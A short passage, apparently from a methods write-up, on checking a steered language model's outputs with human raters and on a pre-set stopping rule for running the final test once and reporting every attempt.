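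The raters then read 150 shuffled completions from the final test: the steered model's 50 completions with the highest judge scores, 50 random ones from the rest of its output, and 50 from the unsteered model. This takes another seven and a half hours and costs $60. If they reject 15 of the highest scorers but only 5 of the random ones, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors, and high scores have probably begun to select for faults. If they reject none of the 50 highest scorers, the true share of bad texts among such high scorers could still be about 6%.

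Under the stopping rule, she also runs the final test only once. If the vector fails and she wants to try another, she writes 100 new test prompts and reports both attempts.
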